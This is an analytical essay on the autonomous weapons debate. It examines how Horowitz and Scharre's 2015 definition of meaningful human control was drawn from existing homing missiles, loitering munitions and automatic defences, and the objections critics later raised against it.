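# Human control over existing weapons as a baseline in the autonomous weapons debate

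## Homing and automatic defensive weapons in service by 2014

An autonomous weapon, in the most common sense of the term, selects and attacks targets on its own after a person has launched it or switched it on. Since about 2013, governments, armed forces and campaigners have argued over whether to ban such weapons, regulate them, or rely on the existing laws of war. They argue mostly about future weapons, but torpedoes have steered themselves onto ships since the Second World War, and since the 1980s warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person firing each burst.

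In March 2015, Horowitz and Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. They argued that a standard of human control for future weapons has to fit the way people already control older, accepted ones. Most of the facts behind the argument come from a companion paper published a month earlier, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015). Whether the argument works depends a good deal on how people actually control a homing missile or an automatic gun.

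### The UN talks and the laws of war

States have discussed the subject mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty for banning or restricting weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its member states decide by consensus, and there were 118 of them in November 2014, according to the *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2014). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, notes that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to the treaty.

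The first talks on lethal autonomous weapons took place over four days in Geneva in May 2014, under a French chair, and drew record attendance, according to UN Geneva's *United Nations Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Concludes* (2014). The chair circulated a four-page summary of the informal talks, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) reported no other formal outcome. Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, report that delegations disagreed even on whether they needed a definition of these weapons. France and the United States thought it was too early for one, while Austria and Germany wanted one. Austria, Germany and Sweden considered it ethically unacceptable to give a machine the power to kill, and called for "meaningful human control", a phrase with no settled meaning.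 The Czech delegation argued that machines that outperformed people might reduce battlefield deaths. In November, the member states agreed to meet again for five days in April 2015.

Like the diplomats, the experts whom the Red Cross gathered that March had no definition of the term (ICRC, 2014). As late as July 2026, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one agrees on what it means.

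Everyone in Geneva agreed that the laws of war apply. Three of their rules come up constantly. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and aim only at combatants. Proportionality requires the attacker to weigh expected civilian casualties against the military advantage, and to hold back if the harm would be excessive. Precaution requires practical steps to keep civilian casualties low. People must follow these rules whatever weapon they use, and they can do so only on the basis of what they know about the target and its surroundings. So it matters a great deal which decisions a person makes before a weapon strikes, and with what information.

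### Who picks the target

Scharre and Horowitz observed that people use the word "autonomy" for at least three unrelated things: the relation between a machine and its operator, the machine's complexity, and the kind of task it performs. A toaster and a land mine are both simple devices that run without supervision, but the mine is dangerous because of its task. The companion paper therefore concentrates on one task, selecting and engaging specific targets, and classifies weapons by the human's role in it.

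- Human in the loop: a person has decided on the individual target, or the specific group of targets, and automation helps the weapon to hit it.
- Human on the loop: the weapon selects and engages targets that no person has specifically decided on, but an operator watches it work and can halt it.
- Human out of the loop: the weapon selects and engages such targets, and no operator can watch and halt it.

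Nearly the same lines run through the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a US directive of November 2012. It was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The likeness has a simple cause. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the directive, as the introduction to Scharre (2023) mentions. (The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has since replaced the 2012 text.)

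Under the 2012 directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A human-supervised system is an autonomous one whose operators can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The department explicitly counted "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including those that find their target only after launch, provided the operators' tactics maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the sensor's view when it switches on.

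The companion paper keeps the three categories but changes the definition of an autonomous weapon system. The earlier definition covered weapons that *can* select and engage targets without further intervention, while the new one covers weapons that people *intend* to select and engage targets that no human has specifically decided to engage. Scharre and Horowitz made the change because some critics had argued that any missile with a sensor "selects" its target. They replied that, on that reading, autonomous weapons would be almost three-quarters of a century old and the whole discussion "a lot of fuss for nothing". Because the new definition depends on how people intend to use a weapon, classifying one requires knowing the doctrine for firing it as well as its technical abilities.

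### Homing weapons

One of the first homing weapons was a German torpedo of the Second World War, the Zaunkönig, or Wren. A submarine crew first had to find an enemy ship, aim the torpedo at it and fire. The torpedo ran straight ahead for 400 metres before its homing device switched on. Two hydrophones, or underwater microphones, then picked up the noise of the ship's propeller, and the torpedo steered towards the noise.

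Submariners did not launch the Wren into open water to look for ships, since that would have wasted a torpedo. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that in use it resembled an unguided projectile with a sensor added to correct the aim. That seems right, although the hydrophones responded to propeller noise and could not identify the particular ship the crew intended to hit. The crew selected that ship through where they pointed the torpedo and when they fired it.

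Air combat today puts far more machinery between the person and the target. Scharre's two-part essay of July 2014, *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, describes a shot beyond visual range. A computer, working mostly from radar, identifies possible targets and passes them to the pilot, who has neither a direct view nor a picture of the other aircraft. The pilot decides whether to attack based on its altitude and speed, whether it answers the electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer, and the general situation. If the missile locks on before launch, it receives data on the specific target while still attached to the aircraft. If it locks on after launch, it carries no data on any particular aircraft, but flies to a point in space, turns on its seeker, and searches for anything that meets its parameters.

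In lock-on-after-launch mode, the pilot selects a target by choosing when and in what direction to launch the missile. The missile itself holds no record of which aircraft the pilot chose. Its seeker has a limited field of view and little time to search, so the pilot times and aims the launch so that only the intended aircraft should be in view when the seeker turns on. If the pilot misjudges, the seeker may detect no aircraft, or a different one that fits the same parameters. In the case Scharre described, the pilot cannot recall the missile after launch.

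Scharre wrote that the pilot "ensures" that the missile engages only the intended targets, while the Department of Defense required tactics that "maximize the probability" of that result. The department's wording is more accurate because nobody can recall the missile after launch. Still, it would be hard to find a military that regards such missiles as out of control. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, noted that the American AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that several air forces use in this way, is considered neither an autonomous weapon nor ethically suspect in itself.

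Other guided weapons are aimed at a location rather than a target's signature. A satellite-guided bomb flies to a set of coordinates, and a cruise missile follows a programmed route by comparing the ground below with a stored map. A person has chosen the exact point, but a cruise missile may take hours to reach it, and the scene can change in that time. Commanders allow for this beforehand by judging the type of target and how likely civilians are to be near it. Some newer missiles, such as the Block IV version of the American Tomahawk, carry a radio link that lets operators redirect them in flight. Scharre and Horowitz argue that guided weapons have on the whole increased human control over force, because air forces can now hit one building, or one floor of it, where they once bombed whole cities. This is hard to dispute as a claim about where explosives land, but it has less bearing on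 what a person knows about the target at the moment of impact.

The American sensor fuzed weapon stretches the idea of a chosen target further than any missile does. A pilot who sees a group of enemy tanks and judges them a proper target releases the weapon over them. It scatters small submunitions called skeets, each with an infrared sensor, and a skeet that detects a hot vehicle below fires an explosive charge down at it. The pilot does not choose which skeet hits which tank, and nobody reviews the individual hits, so the pilot's judgement has to cover everything in the area where the skeets come down. The weapon is still semi-autonomous under the directive, because the definition covers "specific target groups" as well as single targets, and the pilot has chosen the group. Scharre conceded that if a crew dropped the same weapon blindly on an area, with no knowledge of vehicles there, it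 would be selecting its own targets. Crews have little reason to do that, since the skeets stay in the air only briefly and cannot search elsewhere for tanks.

### HARM and Harpy

Two weapons that destroy radars bring out the difference between homing on a chosen target and searching for one. The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) is a homing missile. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that its operators send to an area to fly a search pattern until it detects a radar of the right kind, at which point it dives into the radar and explodes. Their sensors may work in much the same way. Scharre and Horowitz compare their time in the air, dividing maximum range by top speed:

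HARM: 90 km ÷ 1,200 km/h = 0.075 hours, or about four and a half minutes.

Harpy: 500 km ÷ 185 km/h = 2.7 hours.

These figures are rough. HARM's top speed is somewhat above 1,200 km/h, and 2.7 hours is a minimum for the Harpy, which could stay up longer by flying below its top speed. But a Harpy stays in the air about 36 times as long as a HARM, and more precise figures would not close that gap.

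How much the person firing needs to know depends on the weapon's flight time. A HARM flies for four and a half minutes at most, so it is useless unless the crew fires it at a particular radar, because it will run out of fuel before it can search for another. The crew therefore has a specific target and can consider the legal questions of whether it is an enemy radar, what stands next to it, and whether destroying it is worth the risk to people nearby. A Harpy's operators need only believe that there are enemy radars somewhere in a broad area. They decide to attack a class of object in that area over the next few hours, without knowing which radars the weapon will strike. Horowitz pointed out that a Harpy will destroy its target whether the radar sits on a military base or on top of a school. He did not think this made the weapon unpredictable, since its algorithm is simple. The operators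 have to judge distinction and proportionality in advance for a whole area, with less information than a HARM crew has.

The large difference between HARM and Harpy is in range and endurance, which are both matters of degree. Scharre and Horowitz don't specify how many minutes or square kilometres separate a homing missile from a searching one. This hardly matters for HARM and Harpy because they are so far apart, but a missile that could search for twenty minutes would be harder to classify.

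Such cases were rare when they wrote. They believed the Harpy was the only loitering munition in operation, though Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. Many more types have appeared since. The United States had once fielded a comparable weapon, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, to attack Soviet ships beyond the horizon, but withdrew it in the 1990s. Scharre heard from naval officers, in what he called an anecdotal account, that the navy never worked out how to use it. Unless officers knew roughly where the Soviet ships were, they did not know where to fire, and if they had good information, they would have preferred an ordinary homing missile. Scharre also noted that the Harpy's successor, the Harop, puts a person back in charge of choosing the target. He attributed this to militaries' own interest in keeping a link to the weapon, since one in contact with its operators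 is less likely to hit the wrong thing or be wasted.

The companion paper lists one other weapon in service with the human out of the loop, the encapsulated torpedo mine. When a ship passes, it releases a torpedo that pursues a nearby target, whereas an ordinary sea mine explodes where it lies. Russia and China had a model called the PMK-2, while the United States had retired its own.

### Automatic defences

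A crew attacked by a volley of missiles may have no time to approve each shot, so armed forces have built systems that fire by themselves while people supervise. Aegis, on American and allied warships, and Patriot, on land, shoot down aircraft and missiles at some distance. Close-in guns such as the American Phalanx, which dates from 1980 and is used by 25 navies, fire at any that get through. The Russian Arena and the Israeli Trophy protect armoured vehicles by firing at incoming rockets just before they hit.

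At least 30 countries had such systems as of 2015, by Scharre and Horowitz's often-repeated count. The figure is slightly uncertain. The companion paper gives 30 as the number of countries that "use" these defences and, a few lines later, as the number that "employ or have in development" at least one. South Africa's entry was a vehicle protection system not due until 2015. By April that year, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a briefing for delegates to the CCW, that "over 30 nations" already operated them. The range of countries, from the United States, Russia and China to Chile, Bahrain and New Zealand, matters more than the exact number.

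People control these systems at three points. Before any attack, they set the criteria that an incoming object must meet for the system to fire at it. Someone then decides to switch on the automatic mode. According to Horowitz, the operator of a close-in gun normally identifies the incoming missiles or aircraft and fires at them, and turns on the automatic mode only when there are too many to handle. Aegis and Patriot also have modes in which a person approves each engagement. With vehicle protection systems, the rocket arrives too quickly for a person to make such a choice during an attack. Finally, operators watch the system while it runs and can shut it down.

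Operators can shut the system down, but Scharre wrote that they may not realise something is wrong until it has fired at the wrong object. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Supervision of this kind limits how long an error can go on but cannot be relied on to prevent it, so prevention depends mainly on the rules and on the decision to switch the system on.

Armed forces have also limited these weapons to a narrow role. Under its ordinary approval procedures, the US Department of Defense allowed supervised autonomous systems only for local defence of occupied installations and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and barred them from selecting humans as targets. Other uses needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding, though less strict rules covered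 non-lethal uses such as jamming enemy equipment. Scharre and Horowitz found the same limits in practice elsewhere. They also note that operators sit on the ship, vehicle or base that the system protects, so they can physically disable it if the software fails or an enemy hacks it. One possible exception to these limits is a South Korean sentry robot for the border with North Korea. It targets people, but sources disagree on whether it could fire without a person's authorisation.

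A limit to objects can also allow people to be killed. The companion paper's permitted objects are missiles, rockets and aircraft, and aircraft often have crews. The pilots of the friendly planes that Patriot shot down in 2003 died.

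## The 2015 definition of meaningful human control drawn from these weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a dispute over British policy, and automatic ship guns were part of the argument from the start. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". His ministry's 2011 doctrine was looser. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and it presented letting the aircraft fire on its own sensor data as only a small technical step. According to the doctrine, this would be legal if the system properly assessed the laws of war.

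The British NGO Article 36, in *Killer Robots* (2013), replied that a bare promise of human control excludes almost nothing, since somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. It wanted every individual attack to be under *meaningful* human control, with at least these requirements:

- Information: the operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason a specific object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that place.
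- Action: a person starts the attack by a positive act.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

One attack may involve several objects. But Article 36 believes control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require someone to consider the target and its surroundings at the time.

Article 36 cited anti-missile guns on ships and sensor-fuzed munitions as existing weapons that fire on a sensor's signal. People who defend these weapons as lawful argue that the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it works. Article 36 complained that Britain had never said how tight these limits on area and time must be, and feared that they would gradually loosen.

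A stricter proposal came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, or ICRAC, which Noel Sharkey and three other academics founded in 2009. On 14 May 2014, at the first Geneva talks, Denise Garcia delivered its statement of "minimum necessary standards":

- Awareness: a commander or operator has full awareness of the target area and its context, and can perceive and react to any change since the planning of the attack.
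- Deliberation: a person takes an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to think about the target, the need for the attack, and its likely and accidental side effects.
- Abort: someone has a means of suspending or calling off the attack rapidly.

Some of Article 36's staff belonged to ICRAC, so the two lists came from allies. The lists differ mainly in strictness. Article 36 wanted "adequate" information, while ICRAC wanted "full" awareness, and only ICRAC required a way to stop an attack already under way.

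### The catapult and the thrown stone

Scharre had spoken on existing weapons at the same meeting, according to *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2014), a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks. In July he answered ICRAC in print. He granted that the committee had described an ideal form of control, but could not take it seriously as a minimum because "vast swathes" of weapons that nobody objects to would fail it. He wrote that a strict reading of it would ban virtually every weapon since the catapult. He suggested starting from existing weapons and working out how autonomous ones differ.

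Horowitz and Scharre based their paper, subtitled *A Primer*, on that suggestion. They tested ICRAC's awareness condition against the catapult, whose crew lacked perfect, up-to-the-moment knowledge of where the shot would land, and the abort condition against a stone thrown in anger, which nobody can call back. A modern fire-and-forget missile fails both conditions for the same reasons. The primer has no ancient counterexample for the deliberation condition, but a fighter pilot with seconds to decide, or a soldier entering a room with a fraction of a second, would have trouble meeting it.

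This argument works against ICRAC's wording. The committee wrote "full" and "any change" and called the result a minimum, so one acceptable weapon that falls short is enough to refute it. The argument is weaker against the purpose of the abort condition. Very little can change in the few seconds a stone is in the air, but a Harpy may search for nearly three hours. A rule could require a means of recall only for long flights. Horowitz and Scharre dismissed requirements to abort or retarget a weapon after launch as lacking "feasibility and precedent", yet they also noted that some advanced weapons now allow it, so there is a precedent, though a recent one.

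Peter Asaro read out ICRAC's conditions again in Geneva in March 2019. In the version ICRAC published, they apply to "each and every attack", but he offered them as a starting point for discussion and no longer as a minimum. The committee based much of its standard on research into how people reason and how they supervise machines. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapted a scale of levels of control from that research.

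### Why a definition should fit accepted weapons

In one paragraph, the primer gives two reasons why a definition should not exclude weapons that armed forces use without controversy, but the reasons support different conclusions.

One reason is political. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that a definition ruling out such weapons, some of which make civilian casualties less likely, is impractical and that states are unlikely to adopt it. This forecast seems sound, because under the CCW's consensus rule any member that owns a missile the definition would rule out can block the text. India and the United States were hesitant about the concept in May 2014, before states had agreed on what it meant. India found it vague, according to Reaching Critical Will, and the United States objected that it did not capture the full range of human activity in developing, acquiring and using these weapons. But a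 forecast about what states will sign doesn't show how much control people ought to have, because a government may reject even a reasonable standard in order to keep a weapon.

The other reason is that campaigners said they were worried about future weapons, and a definition that a sling already fails cannot identify what is new about them. According to the primer, such a definition "likely misses" the new element. *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons*, the short version on the legal website Just Security, uses "undoubtedly" instead of "likely".

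The logic is sound if the definition is meant to separate new weapons from old. Article 36, however, wanted a legal obligation covering all attacks, and under such an obligation an old weapon that fails to meet it may simply be a bad weapon. The diagnosis also works better for differences in kind than in degree. Slings and loitering munitions both lack a means of recall, but the lack may matter far more for the loitering munition.

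Neither reason shows that people control accepted weapons well enough. Horowitz and Scharre came close to assuming that they do. They observed that automatic defences had existed for decades without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness, citing *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In a footnote elsewhere in the primer, they give the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real case of an accountability gap. Long use without protest is some evidence of adequate control, since armies have their own reasons to avoid hitting the wrong thing, but its strength depends on what outsiders have been able to find out.

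Article 36 (2014), in a memorandum for the Geneva delegates, pointed out that a sensor fuzed weapon searching for the heat of a tank's engine might also respond to a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. Neither the manufacturers nor the states that fielded such weapons had published which civilian objects could match, or what tests they had run. Article 36 also wanted to begin with existing weapons, which makes it hard to see the baseline argument as a quarrel between realists and idealists. It called the controls on these weapons "critical guidance" and asked states to explain them in detail, but did not assume that the explanations would be satisfactory.

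Its other example was Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that compares radar returns with a stored target signature and attacks a match. Crews can program it to start searching only at a given point, or to accept targets only inside a set box. Its users found this form of control unsuitable for the different kind of war in Afghanistan. The rules of engagement there required a person to monitor the attack until the missile hit, and the missile was given additional mechanisms for human oversight of the final choice of target. People who call a weapon uncontroversial may be thinking of the circumstances in which armies have so far used it.

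### From the light bulb to the three components

Before looking at practice, Horowitz and Scharre asked what problems the concept should solve, and found three in the writings of its supporters.

The main concern was accountability. An autonomous weapon that complies with the law when it works properly might still malfunction and strike targets nobody chose, leaving no one to answer for the deaths. Another was moral responsibility. Machines are not moral agents, and weighing civilian lives against military advantage is a moral judgement, so some writers held that a person should make it even if a machine could do so lawfully. The last was controllability. Militaries generally don't want weapons they cannot control, but a military afraid of falling behind a rival may accept more risk, and a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets before it stopped.

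Horowitz and Scharre then took up a thought experiment that Asaro had used. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but has no meaningful control. At the opposite extreme, Horowitz and Scharre put someone who kills an enemy with a sword or bare hands. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) has nearly the same button-pressing example. The idea that such button-pressing is not meaningful control later became one of the two premises from which Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, derived the requirement for meaningful human control. Their other premise was that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all.

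A fighter pilot shooting beyond visual range poses a difficulty because, like the person with the button, the pilot acts on a machine's data. Horowitz and Scharre answer that the pilot combines this data with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the overall situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful and appropriate. The person with the button knows nothing about the context or the consequences. On this account, control requires informed action, but the information can come from a machine.

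This settles the extreme cases. In the law article *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) agreed that a poorly trained person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on is a rubber stamp and a likely scapegoat. But she found a wide grey area between that person and a well-informed operator who approves every action of a weapon. A tired pilot who always trusts the display would fall in that area.

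To find out how much information is enough, the primer surveys five kinds of engagement.

- On the ground, a senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander sends a squad into a building, and each soldier decides whether to fire. All of them make significant decisions, with very different amounts of time.
- In air-to-air combat, the pilot decides within seconds, on data from machines.
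- In attacks from the air on the ground, responsibility moves around. Lawyers, staff and commanders may have chosen a fixed target beforehand, leaving the pilot to carry out the strike. A pilot who meets an unexpected threat may decide alone. In close support of troops, the main responsibility may rest with a controller on the ground.
- At sea, commanders rely heavily on computers to find and identify targets and to steer missiles and torpedoes towards them.
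- With automatic defences, people supervise the system but do not approve each shot.

Horowitz and Scharre found two features in all five. People make conscious decisions with some understanding of what they are doing, and they have enough information to judge whether their own action is lawful. Where several people share the work, each is responsible for their own part and may rely on the others, but not blindly. ICRAC's "full" awareness is inconsistent with this practice, so they adopt Article 36's "adequate" and define it as enough for an informed decision about lawfulness.

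These two features cover accountability and moral responsibility. For controllability, the primer draws on earlier lists by others. UNIDIR had mentioned predictability, the operator's understanding of the system, limits on area and time, and the weapon's mobility. The US directive of 2012, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", calls for safeties in hardware and software, realistic tests against adaptive adversaries, and an interface that trained operators can understand. It also calls for clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits on operation, protection against tampering and hacking, and suitable training and doctrine.

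Horowitz and Scharre published the resulting definition on 16 March 2015. Meaningful human control, in their account, has these components:

1. Decision: human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Information: they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Design and training: the weapon's design and testing, and the training of its operators, ensure effective control over its use.

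Article 36 made accountability a requirement, but the 2015 definition treats it as an expected result of the decision and information components. The definition also omits Article 36's demand that operators know why a specific object has become a target, and the limits on time and area, which were in the source lists but not in the wording of the design and training component.

The survey also could not have found that any of these weapons lacked meaningful control, because Horowitz and Scharre began with weapons whose use they took to be under control, looked for what the cases had in common, and called that meaningful control. They were fairly open about this, writing that control in these cases "can be said to be 'meaningful' in one sense or another". The method describes accepted practice, and a separate argument would be needed to show that the practice is good enough.

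Crootof criticised the primer's definition as imprecise. She expected states to argue over informed decisions, sufficient information and proper training instead of "meaningful" and "control", though she thought the change productive. In 2016 Roff and Moyes brought Article 36's list of requirements closer to the primer's by adding predictable, reliable and transparent technology, which resembles the design and training component. They also included a potential for timely intervention, which is close to what Horowitz and Scharre had rejected in ICRAC's version.

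### Automatic defences and the Harpy

The primer treats automatic defences such as Phalanx as being under meaningful human control, while the companion paper classes them as autonomous. Together, the two papers imply that a weapon can be both autonomous and under meaningful human control. Many campaigners could not accept this because, as Crootof noted, supporters of a ban had begun to define autonomous weapons as those that operate without such control.

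Horowitz and Scharre did not include the Harpy in the primer's survey, although both had written about it before. They did not apply their components to it, so the verdicts here are inferences from their wording.

The decision component is easy to meet. A crew that launches a Harpy makes a conscious decision about using a weapon, and the component does not explicitly require a decision about a particular target. The design and training component looks manageable too, since engineers can test such a simple weapon and operators can learn how it behaves. The primer accepts fire-and-forget missiles because trained operators understand their behaviour and limits, so the inability to recall a Harpy would not count against it.

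Whether the Harpy meets the definition then depends on what "the target" means in the information component. Suppose it can mean a class of object in an area, and a crew sends a Harpy over a stretch of desert where reconnaissance has found enemy air-defence radars and no civilians. The crew would not know which radar the Harpy was going to hit, but could reasonably judge that hitting any of them was lawful. Over a city with radars on rooftops, the same crew would not know enough to make that judgment. On this reading, the Harpy meets the definition in some places but not in others, as a HARM does. The definition would then miss the difference between choosing a target and searching for one, which the companion paper treats as critical. Horowitz and Scharre had criticized ICRAC for missing what was new about autonomy, and the same criticism would apply to their definition.

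If "the target" instead means the individual radar, the Harpy fails the definition wherever it is used, because its crew never has that information. The baseline argument could still hold, since Scharre had described the Harpy as a rare exception among existing weapons. But Phalanx in automatic mode could also fail. When its operators switch it on, they know what sort of object it will shoot at but may not know of any particular missile.

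The definition could keep Phalanx and exclude the Harpy by giving weight to the operator who watches the gun and can stop it, which would bring back a form of the abort condition. It could also limit area and duration, as Article 36 had suggested in its 2014 memorandum. Article 36 reasoned that if the search area is small and fixed and the time window is short, a commander can know what else the sensor might find there. The catapult and the HARM would meet such limits, which fit the examples better than anything in the three components, but someone would still have to decide how large an area and how long a duration to allow.

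### What Horowitz and Scharre left open

Horowitz and Scharre did not take a side on what legal status meaningful human control should have. Some writers treat it as a principle of design and use that helps people comply with the existing laws of war, which apply in the same way whether a person or a machine carries out the attack. Others, whom the primer calls maximalists, want a separate rule that would make a weapon illegal without meaningful human control, even if it could meet every existing requirement. Horowitz and Scharre asked what problem would remain in such a case. Their definition still leans towards the compliance view, because it treats information as sufficient if the operator can ensure that the action is lawful. This gives maximalists little beyond what existing law already requires.

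The primer also leaves open the level at which someone must exercise control. Control could rest with the commander who writes the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack, or the designers who determine what the weapon can do. Article 36 had chosen the individual attack, and the primer asks whether that is the right level ("Why or why not?") but doesn't answer. The answer could decide whether the Harpy is under meaningful human control, because a person clearly controls the decision to launch it but nobody controls which radar it attacks. A year later, Crootof found no agreement on the level of control.

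On 15 April 2015 the think tank CNAS presented the three components to delegates in Geneva. Horowitz and Scharre had called them "standards" in March, but CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) presents them more as findings about how people control weapons "that are not autonomous". That phrase is odd, because the survey behind the components had included automatic defences. CNAS told the delegates that it took no position on whether meaningful human control was a useful or necessary concept, or on whether the CCW should adopt it.

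## Objections to using existing practice as the standard, 2015 to 2021

The baseline argument depends on classifying weapons as semi-autonomous or autonomous. Three days before CNAS addressed the delegates in Geneva, Gubrud (2015) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that there is no usable line between the two. In his view, a missile that finds its target after launch is already acting alone, whatever the person who fired it intended.

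### The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile

The classification mattered because the Pentagon's 2012 directive exempted semi-autonomous weapons, even those meant to kill people, from the senior review it required for most new autonomous ones. The exemption removed only this review, so developers still had to test the weapons and train the operators. The review requirement did not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could waive it in an urgent military need. The Pentagon denied that there was any moratorium, although *Wired* had reported the directive as a promise that a human would always decide when a robot kills.

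Gubrud pointed out that a semi-autonomous weapon could have every technical ability of an autonomous one. It could search for, identify, rank and attack targets, provided a person had "selected" them first. The directive defined selection only as determining that a target or a specific group of targets is to be engaged. It did not specify whether a person could select by location, type or behaviour, or how a weapon should choose if it found a group and could hit only one member. He expected the answers to grow more permissive as the technology improved.

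His main example was an American weapon then entering production, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. In a promotional video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks out one ship among several and plans its final approach, all without contact with a person. In December 2013 he asked officials at a Pentagon robotics competition whether the missile was an autonomous weapon. They did not answer, but a *New York Times* reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

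Scharre and Horowitz had discussed the question with him before he published. They answered that the human's decision about specific targets is what matters, and they preferred not to use the word "decision" for anything the weapon does, since that could raise "murky issues of machine intelligence and free will". In their view, a missile that finds the ship a person has decided to attack is carrying out that person's decision. They also cited the age of the Wren torpedo.

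Gubrud replied that "the fuss is not about the past, it is about the future", and that machines do make decisions in the ordinary engineering sense. An anti-ship missile approaching an unknown vessel compares radar and infrared signals with stored data, scores how well they match, and attacks if the score passes a threshold. If the threshold required complete certainty, the missile would never attack, so there is always some chance that it will mistake a cruise liner for a cruiser with no person there to notice the error.

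Both descriptions fit the same launch. A person chooses which ship to attack, and the missile then identifies an object as that ship. The more the person has narrowed down the possible targets, the less depends on the missile's identification. If the crew knows a warship's position to within a few kilometres and no other vessels are nearby, the missile has little chance of picking the wrong ship. If the crew is working from an old report of a fleet in busy waters, that chance is much greater. Both launches could count as semi-autonomous under the directive, which is the best reason to doubt that the label gives officials the information they need.

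Later accounts of the missile are more modest than the video. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, writes that it can change course to avoid a threat and can continue to its target if it loses contact with its commanders in the last moments. She considers this close to, but short of, the kind of autonomy that worries people. She also doubts that the line has moral weight, though from the opposite direction. If the information is equally good, she sees no significant moral difference between picking out one target and defining the targets inside a box drawn on a map. The condition about information is hard to meet, as the Harpy shows.

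In place of the directive's categories, Gubrud proposed to call any system autonomous once it needs no further human intervention to complete an attack. That makes many weapons in service autonomous, including every missile whose seeker finds its target after launch, and he accepted that nobody could plausibly propose to ban them all. A treaty could exempt everything that already exists, much as a gun law might exempt antiques. He preferred to have negotiators list and describe the permitted classes:

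- Landmines and missiles that fly to fixed coordinates could stay outside the treaty, since other agreements deal with them.
- Automatic defences against incoming munitions could remain, under human supervision, with limits on range and a ban on automatically returning fire at the attacker.
- Weapons that need a person only to say "go" would require an accountable operator to approve each choice between targets and each reading of the sensor data, with an encrypted record for later checks.
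- The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile and similar hunting weapons would be banned or, failing that, strictly limited in number and ability.

This concedes the political half of the baseline argument. Gubrud and the primer would both permit weapons that are already accepted, but he treats them as exceptions, so an exempt missile sets no precedent for its successor. That is an advantage over a definition that has to accommodate every existing weapon. His approach is harder to apply to ordinary homing missiles, which his examples of exempt classes do not include. To permit the AMRAAM and forbid the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, drafters would need to set limits on search time, search area or the choice among targets, which neither Gubrud nor Scharre and Horowitz had specified.

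### Air defence crews as supervisors

A perfect classification of existing weapons would still not show whether people control the accepted ones well. Ship guns and missile batteries had seemed an uncontroversial part of the baseline. In 2020 even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to operate within the bounds of meaningful human control, because they fire at munitions within tight limits and a person can override them.

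Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, objected to using existing practice as the standard. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, from close-in guns to defences against ballistic missiles, and traced how successive upgrades had automated more of the work. Several close-in systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. That is probably too little time for a supervisor to deliberate usefully.

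The catalogue draws on manufacturers' brochures, press reports and other open sources, and its compilers call it indicative. Manufacturers may exaggerate what a system can do, and the rules of engagement, which determine how often a crew may use the automatic mode, are mostly secret. The six-second figure is therefore evidence about the machines. To learn about the people who operate them, Bode and Watts turned to cases in which air defences had shot down the wrong aircraft.

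They concluded that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, and that the job left to them was both minimal and impossibly complex. An operator has little to do while the system works, and must then spot a rare error within seconds and overrule a process he may not understand. Because armed forces kept adding automation anyway, they had tacitly accepted this as a proper role for a person. Bode and Watts feared that the practice would undercut any standard that diplomats wrote in Geneva. They set three conditions for control, besides the ability to abort an attack:

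- Functional understanding: operators know how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses.
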